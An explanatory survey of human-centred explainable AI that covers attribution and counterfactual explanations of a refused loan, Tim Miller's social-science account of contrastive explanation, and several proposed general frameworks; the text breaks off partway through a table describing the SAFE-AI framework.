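# Human-centred explainable AI and the missing general framework for explaining AI systems to users

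## What is explainable AI, and what does "human-centred" add?

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on how to make the outputs or workings of AI systems understandable to people. Its methods are meant to explain, for example, why a program marked a medical scan as suspicious or why a bank's software turned down a loan application. Researchers often use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" interchangeably, as Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues note in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025). The terms "explainer", for the party that gives an explanation, and "explainee", for the person who receives it, are more settled.

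The need to explain AI systems is old. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, already had a significant explanation component, as Martens, Shmueli and colleagues point out in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025). People had written MYCIN's rules by hand, so the program could show which of them had led to a diagnosis. Modern machine learning models instead extract their own patterns from data, and a neural network stores these patterns as millions of numbers that people didn't write and can't interpret just by reading them. Researchers call such a model opaque, or a black box.

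Courts have added to the demand for explanations. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone operator had turned away after an automated credit check. It held that the customer had a right to an explanation good enough to understand and challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

### A refused loan, explained three ways

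Suppose that a bank's model scores applicants out of 100 and the bank lends to anyone with 50 points or more. The average applicant earns £45,000, has modest debts and scores 60. A woman who earns £30,000 and has larger debts scores 30, and the bank refuses her. (The scores are fictional. The two incomes come from a well-known example discussed below.)

One way to explain the refusal is feature attribution, which scores how much each input, or "feature", contributed to the output. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes attribution as by far the most common group of methods for opaque models. A popular version, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In simplified form, SHAP starts from the average applicant, swaps in the woman's values one at a time in every possible order, and averages the change each value makes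 to the output.

Suppose the model gives 45 points to someone with her income and average debts, and 55 to someone with an average income and her debts. Replacing the average income with hers then lowers the score by 15 points if it is done before replacing the debts (60 to 45) and by 25 if it is done after (55 to 30), an average of 20. Her debts lower it by 5 or 15, an average of 10. The explanation is "income −20, debts −10", which adds up to the 30-point gap between her and the average applicant.

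LIME, another popular method, generates many slightly altered copies of the application, runs them through the model, and fits a simple linear formula to the results (Liao and Varshney, *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, 2022). The weights in that formula are the scores.

A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change in the inputs that would have led to a different result. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank refuses you a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have approved it on £45,000. All other inputs stay constant, and ideally the change is the smallest one that works. Wachter and her co-authors add that several counterfactuals often help more than one, because the person may be unable to make the smallest change.

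At the fictional bank the counterfactual is true, since an income of £45,000 would bring the woman to 55 points. It also brings out the limited effect of her debts, which the attribution obscures. They lower her score by 10 points, but reducing them to the average would raise it only to 45, and the bank would refuse her again.

The remaining option is to replace the opaque model with one simple enough to read. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, ran a public contest on this using real applications for credit secured on a home. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021) report in *AI Explainability 360* that their entry had two rules with three conditions each. It was right 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the most accurate model of any kind. FICO had data scientists study the explanations and then predict each model's output. It scored the entries on the accuracy and speed of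 these predictions, and the two-rule model came first.

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), by Chen, Lin and colleagues, describes another entry, which works by adding up points. One of its inputs is an external risk estimate, where lower numbers indicate higher risk. An applicant with an estimate of 33 falls below four thresholds, which add 0.782, 0.748, 0.595 and 0.768 points of risk. Subtracting a fixed adjustment of 1.094 gives 1.799, and anyone can check this calculation by hand.

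All of these explanations describe the model, not the world. Martens and his co-authors distinguish the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". A model may use income because it is correlated with something else that makes people repay. In that case, the counterfactual about £45,000 correctly describes how the bank's software decides but doesn't explain well why people default.

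### Local or global, post-hoc or built-in

A local explanation covers a single decision, and a global explanation covers the behaviour of the whole model. The attribution and the counterfactual above are local, while the two rules, read in full, are global. A bank's data science team that worked with Arya and colleagues wanted both kinds. It wanted to know which features generally matter most to the model. For a given decision, it also wanted to know which features drove it, what minimal change would alter it, and whether similar applicants get the same answer.

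Explanations also differ in where they come from. A post-hoc explanation comes after the system has acted, usually from a separate method such as SHAP or LIME. With built-in interpretability (some authors write "ante-hoc" or "directly interpretable"), the model itself is the explanation. Both kinds of explanation can be global, covering the whole model, or local, covering a single decision. A small decision tree has built-in interpretability, and a reader can take in the whole tree or follow the one branch that led to a refusal. Global post-hoc explanations usually use a surrogate model, a simple model that engineers train to imitate the opaque one.

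Researchers disagree about how far to trust post-hoc explanations, which may not be faithful, meaning that they may not accurately reflect what the system did. Martens and colleagues describe a refusal attributed to "employment stability" when the model never used it, and approximate SHAP explanations that list different important features between two runs. Chen and colleagues describe a person who receives two messages about the same credit score, one with praise for using little credit and the other with a warning about having too few accounts. It is unclear from these messages whether the person should borrow more or less.

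Liao and Varshney accept that post-hoc methods are approximations, but argue that an approximation can be enough for some purposes. A rough rule can be enough to guess what a system will do next, but diagnosing a fault requires the actual chain of causes. They also give practical reasons for companies to choose opaque models, such as better performance on a given dataset and less manual preparation. The FICO contest suggests that in consumer credit, the loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model can be small. But credit records are organised in columns with clear meanings, and the result does not carry over to photographs or free text.

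### Explainable to whom?

In 2020, Ehsan and Riedl named the human-centred approach in *Human-centered Explainable AI* and based it on the question "explainable to whom?" The engineer who builds a self-driving car and the passenger who rides in it need different things from an explanation.

The same holds for the loan. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) follows a loan application through a bank and matches explanations to the people involved. The table adapts this scenario and adds a credit-risk specialist as the domain expert.

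| Who asks | What they want to know about the refusal | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Is the model unsure about cases like this one, and can I improve it? | A breakdown of where the model is more and less confident |
| Domain expert (credit-risk specialist) | Do the factors behind it make sense in lending? | A readable surrogate of the whole model |
| End user (loan officer) | Should I follow this recommendation? | Similar past applicants and what the bank decided |
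| Person affected (applicant) | Why me, and what can I change? | A counterfactual about things within her control |
| Regulator | Does the system as a whole obey the law? | A global account of the model, with documentation |

It is easy to confuse the end user with the person affected. The loan officer uses the software every day, while the applicant may never see it but has to live with the result. Other authors list somewhat different roles; Liao and Varshney, for instance, include business owners who must decide whether to adopt a system. They also warn that a person's role is only a rough guide to the explanation they need. A loan officer in her first week needs an overview of the model, and a month later she needs the reasons for a particular decision.

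A human-centred approach mainly changes where the work starts and what counts as success. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) observe in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* that many XAI algorithms began as tools for engineers to inspect their own models. A human-centred researcher starts from what the person receiving the explanation knows, needs and is trying to do, and tests whether the explanation helps. On this view, explainability depends on that person as well as the model. If a bank published every number in its neural network, an applicant still wouldn't understand its decision. The computer scientist Tim Miller had been arguing since 2017 that explanations should follow the way people explain things to one another.

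Latvia offers a recent example of the gap. Since 20 November 2026, when a lender there refuses a loan after automated processing, the borrower can demand a clear explanation and a human review, according to bb.lv's *Отказ в кредите теперь необходимо объяснять* (2026). The lender may reply that the applicant's debts are too high for her income. Specialists at Kredītreitings.lv, a service that offers to help people understand such answers, say this meets the formal duty. But she still doesn't know how far over the limit she is, which debt matters most, or whether another bank would decide differently.

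One risk of human-centred explanation is that people can prefer explanations that are less faithful to the system. In a case study, Ehsan and Riedl trained a neural network on more than 2,000 spoken comments from people playing the video game *Frogger*, then used it to produce reasons, in everyday English, for the moves of a separate game-playing program. One version used only the part of the screen that the program took into account, while another used the whole screen, including things that did not affect the program's choice. Where the context allowed, participants preferred the more detailed reasons, which came from the whole-screen version.

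### Four things called a "framework"

Researchers who propose a "framework" for explanation may have quite different things in mind.

Some mean a formal definition of explanation. In *An Abstract Framework for Agent-Based Explanations in AI*, Ciatto, Calvaresi and colleagues (2020) write I_A(X) for how easily an agent A can make sense of an object X, from 0 to 1. Explaining X means producing another object X′ with I_A(X′) > I_A(X). If X is a model, an admissible X′ must also perform nearly the same as X on the inputs in question. For example, X could be the bank's neural network and X′ a two-rule imitation of it, though whether the imitation counts as an explanation depends on who A is.

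Others mean a system architecture, a plan of the parts an explaining program needs and the information they exchange. Matarese, Rea and Sciutti (2021) propose one for robots in *A User-Centred Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction*.

A framework can also be a design procedure for the team that builds a product. In the procedure proposed by Liao, Pribić and colleagues, the team first collects users' questions, then chooses techniques that can answer them.

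Finally, there are evaluation schemes, such as the one in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). It sorts tests of explanations into those with real users doing real tasks, those with people doing simplified tasks, and those without people, which use a formal proxy for explanation quality.

Some proposals mix these. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni et al., 2018) combines a design procedure with advice on which evaluation to use at each stage. Systems described as frameworks can also be narrow, such as Chen and colleagues' system for lending. A general framework would have to apply across AI techniques, contexts of use and audiences.

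### The charge that solutions are ad hoc

Matarese and colleagues, who work on human-robot interaction, claimed in 2021 that explainable AI had not reached a complete human-centred characterisation, and that it lacked a more general approach because researchers preferred ad-hoc solutions. They cite earlier authors on both points but offer no count of their own, so the claims need checking against the wider literature.

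They say the most complex solutions are ad hoc in three respects: the AI technique being explained, the context in which people use the system, and the audience. A method that traces gradients through a neural network is of no use once the bank switches to a large collection of decision trees. Chen and colleagues' model is built so that the estimated risk never falls when certain risk factors get worse, which suits the rules of lending but would mean little in a program that labels photographs. A SHAP chart can suit a data scientist, but Martens and colleagues include it in their list of bad explanations, as an incoherent one, when a bank gives it to a lay applicant as the reason for a refusal.

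A method can be general in one respect and ad hoc in another. LIME works with any model that returns a prediction, but its list of weights may mean nothing to a loan applicant. Generality is also easier to achieve in some kinds of framework than in others. Ciatto and colleagues' definition covers every audience because it leaves the audience as a variable, A, but anyone who builds an explainer has to specify what A is.

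## What did Tim Miller ask explainable AI to do?

Four years before Matarese and colleagues called explainable AI ad hoc, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) argued in *Explainable AI* that most AI researchers were building explanations for themselves rather than for the people who would use the systems. They took the idea from *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, where Alan Cooper argues that software is badly designed because programmers make the design decisions and design for people like themselves. Similarly, an engineer who knows a model thoroughly is badly placed to judge what a layperson needs to hear about it. Miller and colleagues wanted researchers to build on what philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists already knew about explanation, and to test the results on people.

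### Seventeen papers on a reading list

To see whether researchers were doing either, they reviewed the 23 papers on the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. The organisers had asked the research community for suggestions, but the three authors had made none, so they hadn't biased the selection towards their own argument. They excluded one paper, a survey of explanation research in cognitive science by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, because it was an example of the work they wanted AI researchers to read. They judged 17 of the other 22 to be about explainable AI.

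They scored each paper on its use of social science. A paper got 1 if it cited at least one article, based on behavioural data, about how people explain things, and 2 if it also described an explanation algorithm derived from such work. They separately recorded whether the paper's evaluation used data from studies of human behaviour.

Eleven of the 17 papers scored 0 on social science, four scored 1 and one scored 2. The last paper's score was unclear because an article it cited could not be found. Four papers were backed by tests with people, ten were not, and the remaining three were reviews or position papers with nothing to test.

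The paper-by-paper scores in the appendix add up to these totals, but the authors' summary is slightly wrong. They write that only four papers on the topic cited relevant social science and that one of these built a model on it. By their own criteria, a paper that scores 2 has also cited social science, so the number is five. The one paper that scored 2 is a 2005 article on explanation in case-based reasoning (solving new problems by adapting old solutions). A 2 requires an algorithm, but the appendix lists this article as a survey with no model to evaluate, so there may be no paper that derived an algorithm from social science. None of the five papers that cited social science was among the four that reported tests with people.

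Miller and colleagues call their survey illustrative and far from comprehensive, though they say it matches their wider reading. A score of 0 did not mean that a paper was poor. They gave the paper that introduced LIME a 0 for social science, yet praised it because the LIME researchers had run their own series of experiments to learn how people judge explanations. Miller and colleagues also did not want a user study in every paper, since simpler tests can be enough for a method in early development. Seventeen papers suggested by volunteers can't establish how common the problem was, but they make it plausible that a researcher in 2017 could work on explanation without reading anything about how people explain.

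### What people do when they explain

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a much longer work first circulated in 2017, covers the reading that the three had in mind. It surveys over 250 publications from the social sciences and philosophy and relies heavily on four authors. The psychologist Denis Hilton treats explanation as a kind of conversation, and the philosopher Peter Lipton analysed what it means to explain one thing rather than another. Bertram Malle studied how people explain behaviour, and Lombrozo studied which explanations they prefer.

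Miller divides explanation into two processes and a product. In the cognitive process, someone works out the causes of an event and selects some of them, and the product is the resulting explanation. In the social process, the explainer passes on knowledge until the explainee has enough to understand the causes. He thinks that most work in explainable AI stops at identifying causes, which he calls causal attribution, and that this is often the easiest part. On this view, the refused applicant who is given "income −20, debts −10" still has to make an explanation from it herself.

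He then draws four findings from the literature. The first is that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if they mention only what happened. Following Lipton, he calls the event that happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason for that too. In an experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon, some participants described robots and others explained why a robot belonged to a certain category. Those who described robots mentioned more features overall, while those who explained picked out the features that distinguished the categories.

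When a person asks why a system produced one outcome (the fact) rather than another (the foil), she shows which part of the system she has misunderstood. The explainer can then leave out everything that the fact and the foil share.

The next finding is that people select causes when they explain an event. They rarely expect the complete cause, and normally make do with one or two causes out of many. Hilton drew the causal chain of a story about a fatal car crash. The story was only a few paragraphs long, but the chain had more than 20 events and 30 causes. In the story, which comes from an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, a teenager on drugs drives a truck into Mr Jones's car. In one version Mr Jones has taken an unusual route home to enjoy the view, and in another he has taken his normal route but left early. Participants imagined themselves as his family and completed a sentence beginning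 "if only". They tended to imagine changing whatever was unusual in the version they had read. When they imagined themselves as the teenager's family, they more often changed something the teenager had done.

Other experiments suggest that people favour causes that are controllable or recent. Girotto and colleagues told participants about a Mr Bianchi, who came home late and found his dying wife. He had stopped at a bar, and three things beyond his control, such as unusual traffic, had also delayed him. When participants imagined how the outcome could have been avoided, they overwhelmingly removed the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence. The evidence that people favour recent causes is less direct. Dale Miller and Gunasegaram had participants play teachers choosing exam questions, and they chose easier ones if they believed the students had already studied. The researchers interpreted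 this as showing that people expect the blame for a bad result to fall on whatever happened last.

These experiments studied which event people mentally undo when they look for a cause, but Miller reports that much the same criteria govern which causes they then mention. People are especially likely to choose deliberate acts. If someone dies from poison in a meal, people name the poison, but if somebody put it there to kill him, they name the intention instead.

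According to Malle, people explain deliberate acts by reasons, meaning what the person believed and wanted, and unintended behaviour by mere causes. People extend this habit to things without minds. In 1944 Heider and Simmel showed viewers a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen, and the viewers described the shapes' intentions and emotions. Miller therefore expects people to want reasons from robots and other systems that pursue goals. Reasons are fairly easy to supply for a planning program because its goals are explicit in the code. Malle also allows for background factors such as personality, and an explanation of a planner can treat its fixed rule of choosing the lowest-cost action as one of these factors.

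Explanations are also social. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a fight at school, and asked them to explain the assault to another person. Some participants believed the listener already knew about George's character, and others believed the listener knew about the circumstances of the fight. Participants picked causes that the listener hadn't heard of. According to Hilton, this is because explanations follow the rules of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice set out: say what you believe, say as much as the listener needs, keep to what is relevant, and be clear.

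Saying too much also does harm. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student called David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Irrelevant details about David made the predictions less extreme in both cases. The effect vanished in a follow-up study when the researchers said they had picked the details at random, which suggests that people normally assume a speaker has a reason for mentioning something. Users may assume the same about every feature in a chart that shows 30 of them.

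Miller's remaining finding, headed "Probabilities probably don't matter", is that citing a statistic is less effective than citing a cause, although truth and likelihood do matter. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. In her experiments, Lombrozo described a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several at once. Participants preferred the single disease, and many still did after learning how common each disease was, even though the combination was more likely. The preference weakened further when she told them the probability of the combination.

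The experiments show that people will accept a less likely explanation if it is simpler. They do not test whether a statistic satisfies people as an explanation. Miller relies mainly on examples like the exam for that, and he has less evidence on this point than on contrast, selection or conversation.

### A spider, a beetle and an octopus

Miller illustrates all this with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods (animals such as insects and spiders) for biologists. It relies on the following features.

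| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

A user asks why a program labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle. The program answers that the animal has eight legs, like a spider, while beetles have six. This answer is contrastive because it explains why the program chose one label over the other. It is also selected because it mentions only the legs, although the eyes or wings would also have distinguished the two animals.

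The user then asks why the program thinks there are eight legs and not six. The program replies that it counted them, and highlights them in the picture. The user is now asking how the program produced an input, so the earlier kind of answer, about what spiders are like, would be useless. The reply also shows that a visual explanation can be part of a conversation.

Next the user asks how the program knows that spiders have eight legs. The program answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider". This answer gives a cause, since the pattern in the data made the program associate eight legs with spiders. That sets it apart from the statistical answers that people are supposed to find unsatisfying. Miller takes a similar example from Josephson and Josephson, in which "All the balls in the bag are red" explains why someone drew a red ball, but not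 why that ball is red.

Finally, the user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too. The program answers that its function is only to classify arthropods. The question is now about the system's purpose, and neither the picture nor the training data describes it.

To hold this deliberately idealised exchange, a program would need a record of how it had counted the legs and of what it had learned from which data, some representation of its own purpose, and a memory of what it had already told the user. A feature attribution method such as SHAP provides none of these.

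### How to compute a contrast

Miller's companion paper, *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), expresses contrast mathematically. He starts from the definition of a cause given by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who describe a situation using variables and functions that link them. The arthropod program has five variables for the features and one for the output. A function looks up the output in the table and returns "unknown" for any combination of features that isn't there.

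Informally, a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts and the outcome both hold in the actual case.
2. If the facts had been different, the outcome would not have occurred, where the test may hold some other variables at their actual values.
3. No smaller set of these facts meets the first two conditions.

Having eight legs is an actual cause of the output "spider". The picture shows eight legs and the output is "spider", but if only the number of legs were different, the output would be "unknown". The cause is also a single fact, so it can't be reduced any further. But the same reasoning applies to the eight eyes and to the absence of a stinger, wings and compound eyes, so the question "Why a spider?" has five equally good answers.

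Miller distinguishes two kinds of contrastive question. A counterfactual question has the form "Why P rather than Q?", where Q did not happen. A bi-factual question has the form "Why P here but Q there?", where both happened in different situations.

The answer to a counterfactual question is a pair of lists. One gives the actual values of some variables, and the other gives the values that the same variables would need for the foil. In plain words, the definition requires that:

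1. the actual values are at least part of a cause of the fact;
2. the foil did not happen;
3. in some hypothetical variation of the case, the alternative values are at least part of a cause of the foil;
4. the two lists have no value in common;
5. no longer list meets the other conditions.

The requirement that the lists have nothing in common comes from Lipton, who called it the Difference Condition. Under this condition, an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a causal difference between them.

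Under the definition, the answer to "Why a spider rather than a beetle?" is that the animal has eight legs instead of six, eight eyes instead of two, simple eyes instead of compound ones, and no wings instead of two. The answer leaves out the stinger because neither animal has one. Miller proves that changing every value in a complete contrastive cause to its alternative brings about the foil. Here, making the four changes to the spider's row of the table produces the beetle's row.

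This saves only one cause out of five. Miller's own worked example, why something is a bee rather than a fly, saves three, because bees and flies have the same number of legs, number of eyes and type of eye. The explanation needs to mention only the stinger and the wings. Contrast shortens an explanation most when the fact and the foil are alike, as they may often be when a person has mistaken one for the other.

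In the imagined conversation, however, the program's answer included only the legs. Miller narrows several differences to one by leaving out what the explainee already knows. He represents her knowledge as the set of situations she considers possible, and an explanation has to settle something she is unsure about. Suppose the picture shows a spider that has lost a leg. The program returns "unknown", and she asks why it didn't return "spider". The explanation is that the animal has seven legs and a spider must have eight. If she doesn't know how the program classifies animals, an extended version of the definition adds the missing rule to the explanation.

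But if she is unsure about both the legs and the eyes, the definition gives no reason to prefer one to the other. It doesn't include the preferences for abnormal, recent and controllable causes. Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility, which Miller describes in his survey, is one possible way to rank causes. A cause has responsibility 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone. For example, a panel of three decides loans by majority vote and unanimously refuses one. One other member would have to switch sides before any single vote became decisive, so each member's responsibility is 1/2. The measure predicted well how participants divided responsibility among the members of a team. But it can't rank the spider's five features, because changing any one of them is enough to lose the label, so all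 five have a responsibility of 1.

Bi-factual questions are simpler, because nobody has to imagine a situation in which the foil happens. The values in one list are part of a cause of the first outcome, those in the other are part of a cause of the second, and the lists again share no values. The answer to "Why is this picture a spider but that one a beetle?" gives the same four differences as before. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her but accepted her neighbour is also asking a bi-factual question. The definition also covers software updates. If a new version gives a different answer for the same picture, the explanation can cite a change in the program's functions instead of a change in its inputs. When Miller revised the paper in 2020, he knew of no other work in explainable AI that dealt with such questions.

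Miller presents the model as general and applies it to a planning program as well as to classification. Much like Ciatto and colleagues, he does not specify the audience, and the model treats the explainee's knowledge as a variable. So when Matarese and colleagues said a general framework was missing, one already existed, but only as a formal definition and for one family of questions.

The definition is hard to apply to a neural network that labels photographs, because it needs variables that mean something to people, such as legs, and the network starts from pixels. Miller suggests in the survey that a system should keep a separate, more abstract model of its own decisions for explaining them. He accepts that this model may be only an approximation, which raises the same doubts about faithfulness as post-hoc methods do.

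The program also has to know the foil, which people often leave out of their questions. Lipton showed that reading "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not P?" doesn't help, because the answer would still have to list every cause. The program could ask the person for the foil, guess it from her gaze or gestures, or assume that she is comparing the result with the normal case. A program that diagnoses glaucoma, for example, could compare the patient with typical people who don't have it.

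### What he left to others

Miller doesn't survey explainable AI methods and refers readers elsewhere for that. He also doesn't build a system or run an experiment to test whether explanations improve when they follow his findings. He limits himself to everyday explanations of particular events, rather than the general relationships that interest scientists. He admits that the findings won't be practical in every application and that the models from social science need refining before a machine can use them. He says his formal definitions can't be proved correct, only shown to be consistent and to agree with properties that philosophers accept.

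Other researchers have turned the findings into a checklist. For example, *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (October 2026) says a good explanation is contrastive, social, selected and causal, and criticises an earlier method for giving numerical reasons instead of causes. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) adopts Miller's division of explanation into a social and a cognitive process, but assigns the cognitive process to the explainee, who infers the best cause from what the explainer says. In Miller's version, the explainer does most of this reasoning.

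On a checklist, a method can count as contrastive because it compares the output with some alternative, even if the user didn't have that alternative in mind. Miller similarly complains that many systems accept a question about a fact and a foil but then explain each separately, leaving the user to find the difference. Later authors did design whole systems around fact and foil, and in 2023 Miller proposed that AI systems should help people weigh their own hypotheses rather than defend a recommendation.

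### Should machines explain the way people do?

Räz (2024) argues in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* that not all explanations are contrastive. Miller's survey includes a similar view from Van Bouwel and Weber, who say that surprised people ask contrastive questions, but merely curious people may want an unbroken account of how something came about. McDonnell, however, draws on philosophy to argue that good explanations need a contrastive structure, according to *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024).

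The disagreement matters less for the design of AI systems than it seems to. A refused applicant has a foil because she expected a loan. A regulator who wants to know how the whole lending model works may not have one, but Miller focuses on particular events and largely leaves that request aside.

A related worry is that experts need scientific explanations rather than everyday ones. *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)*, which takes medicine as its case, separates scientific explanation from other forms of explainable AI and gives it its own structure. Researchers also disagree about older theories of explanation. Miller and colleagues advised against the deductive model, which explains an event by deriving it from general laws and the circumstances, because psychologists no longer accept it as a description of how people explain. But Erasmus and colleagues defended it for AI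 in 2021, along with three other accounts from the philosophy of science. Páez replies in *Axe the X in XAI* that they were wrong to think these accounts apply to deep neural networks as they would to any natural phenomenon.

The evidence from psychology supports the claim that laypeople who ask about a single decision are unlikely to want a derivation, but it can't settle this dispute. A derivation from the laws of mechanics may be a good explanation of an orbit, even if nobody explains a slammed door that way.

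Even laypeople may not always want a contrastive explanation. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) compared six explanations of algorithmic decisions that differed in how they used contrast and how much information they included. Contrastive explanations were not generally the most preferred or the most understandable. Which ones people valued depended on who they were, what the explanation was about, and when and how they received it. Miller had argued that laypeople would find contrastive explanations more intuitive, but he was extrapolating from how people explain things to one another. The result counts against using his findings as fixed rules, though it fits his broader point that a good explanation depends on its context.

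The most consequential objection is that people's habits of explanation include errors. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) lists several that can lead users to misread an explanation of an AI system. They may give more weight to negative information than to equally strong positive information, or form an opinion from whatever they see first. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes experiments in which people noticed when an explanation was missing but could be satisfied by a "placebic" one, which has the form of an explanation but hardly any content.

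A designer who aims for explanations that people like may therefore end up exploiting these weaknesses. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful to the model as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user. People understand and trust a model more readily when it matches their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, an explanation that shares the mistake can score well in a user test. Researchers then copy the methods that score best and unintentionally spread the bias. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), which builds on Miller's survey, also treats the pursuit of merely plausible explanations as an ethical issue.

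Miller gives the critics some support when he writes that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if the aim is to win trust or to get someone to act in a beneficial way. For the bank, this could mean telling an applicant a neat story about her income when the model had relied on something else.

Herman proposes two remedies. One is to separate the steps: first produce the most faithful explanation possible, then simplify it for the user. A decision tree that imitates the model might be 40 levels deep at first, and the designer would cut it to 10. Since the full version still exists, anyone can measure what the cut has cost. The other remedy is to write the user's expectations into the formula that the explanation has to optimise, by adding the term

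C × Σ (what the user expects − what the explanation predicts)²

where C, between 0 and 1, stands for how strongly the user trusts her own judgement over the explanation. At C = 0 the term vanishes, and at higher values the explanation pays a growing penalty for contradicting her. This makes the concession to the user visible and adjustable, but it requires knowing what she expects, which Herman concedes is expensive to find out.

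The four findings don't all carry the same risk. Leaving out what a spider and a beetle have in common, or what the listener already knows, makes an answer shorter without making it false. Catering to a liking for simple causes or for explanations that confirm existing beliefs is dangerous because these preferences can favour explanations for reasons other than truth. Selection is risky even when every statement is true. Miller reports an experiment in which Kulesza and colleagues varied how accurate a song recommender's explanations were and how many of the underlying causes they covered. Explanations that were both accurate and complete gave users the best understanding of the program but required more effort. Users liked accurate but incomplete explanations least and requested clarification most often when given them.

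## What do the proposed general frameworks specify?

Miller's formal model dealt only with contrastive questions about particular events. In 2020 and 2021, three research groups published frameworks that aimed to cover more of what explaining involves. One started from a mathematical definition of explanation, another from an inventory of what people need to know, and the third from a design for a robot that answers questions about its own actions.

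### Explanation as an easier model

Ciatto and colleagues distinguish explaining from interpreting. The recipient, which can be a person or a program, interprets an object by assigning a meaning to it. Explaining the object means producing a new one that the recipient can interpret with less effort.

Nobody can normally observe I_A(X), the score for how easy X is for A, because it depends on what goes on in A's mind. Ciatto and his co-authors say they only need to know how the scores rank, where I_A(X) > I_A(Y) means that A finds X easier than Y. The full version of their paper, *Agent-Based Explanations in AI* (Ciatto, Schumacher and colleagues), compares a neural network with a decision tree trained on the same data. Engineers can draw both as diagrams of connected nodes, but most people will find the tree easier because its nodes refer to things they recognise.

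When the object is an AI model M, the explanation is another model M′. The requirement that both perform nearly the same, which the authors call fidelity, reads:

Δf(M(Z), M′(Z)) < δ

Z is a set of inputs, and M(Z) and M′(Z) are the two models' outputs for them. Δf measures the difference between the models' performance, and δ is a small tolerance. The explanation is global if Z contains all the data, and local if Z contains only some of the data or a single case.

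The framework doesn't specify how to calculate Δf. If Δf is the difference in accuracy, it can be zero even when two models often disagree. For example, if a bank's model and its imitation each classify 80 of 100 applicants correctly but make their mistakes on different people, they disagree about 40 applicants. Counting disagreements would solve this problem. But even two models that always agree may reach their outputs in different ways, so fidelity in this sense is weaker than faithfulness.

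People don't see a model directly. They see a representation of it, such as a diagram, a chart or a list of rules. An explanation M′ is therefore "clear" for A if it has a representation R′ that A finds sufficiently easier than the original representation R:

I_A(R′) − I_A(R) > ε

This condition needs more than an order, which can show that A finds the tree easier than the network but not whether the gap is larger than some threshold ε. To apply the condition, a researcher would need a measurable substitute for I_A, such as a score in a user test, and the framework doesn't supply one.

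Considering representations clarifies that there are two ways to make a model more understandable. An engineer can show the same model differently, for example by plotting the boundary between the cases a neural network accepts and refuses instead of drawing its connections. She can also replace the model, for example with a decision tree extracted from the network, which comes with a kind of diagram that the network doesn't have.

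Ciatto and colleagues checked that their definitions were general enough by using them to restate four problems from Guidotti and others' well-known survey of explanation methods. Explaining a model means finding an M′ that is faithful and clear across all the data, and explaining an outcome means doing the same around a particular case. Inspecting a model means changing only the representation. Designing a transparent model means building one that A can read from the start.

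The definitions fit most of the methods in the survey, but some are awkward to classify. Partial dependence plots, which chart how a model's output changes with one input, appear under both model explanation and model inspection. Ciatto and his co-authors also count methods that highlight the important parts of a picture as ways of producing an M′, but a highlighted picture makes no predictions to compare with the original model's outputs.

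The paper sketches how an explainer and an explainee would talk to each other. Either can begin. The explainer offers a new representation or a new model, and the explainee responds, perhaps by asking for more detail about one part. If the explainer reaches its most detailed representation and the explainee still doesn't understand, it declares that the explanation has failed. The paper leaves the details, including how the two would agree on a representation, to future work.

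### What people need to know

In *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, Sanneman and Shah (2022) try to specify what the recipient of an explanation needs. They first published the framework in 2020 and based it on human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

The central concept, situation awareness, became prominent in aviation as cockpits grew more automated and pilots had to keep track of what the aircraft was doing. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley divides it into perceiving the relevant things around you, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them soon. Sanneman and Shah match a level of explanation to each of these three parts. Their example is a rover that looks for water on another planet while an engineer monitors its condition and a scientist monitors its research.

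| Level | What the explanation covers | For the engineer | For the scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | What the system did or decided, and from which inputs | Battery level and planned path | The image of a rock and the rover's classification of it |
| 2. Comprehension | Why it did so, and how this relates to its goals | How much power the path uses and which terrain is impassable | Features behind the classification, such as colour |
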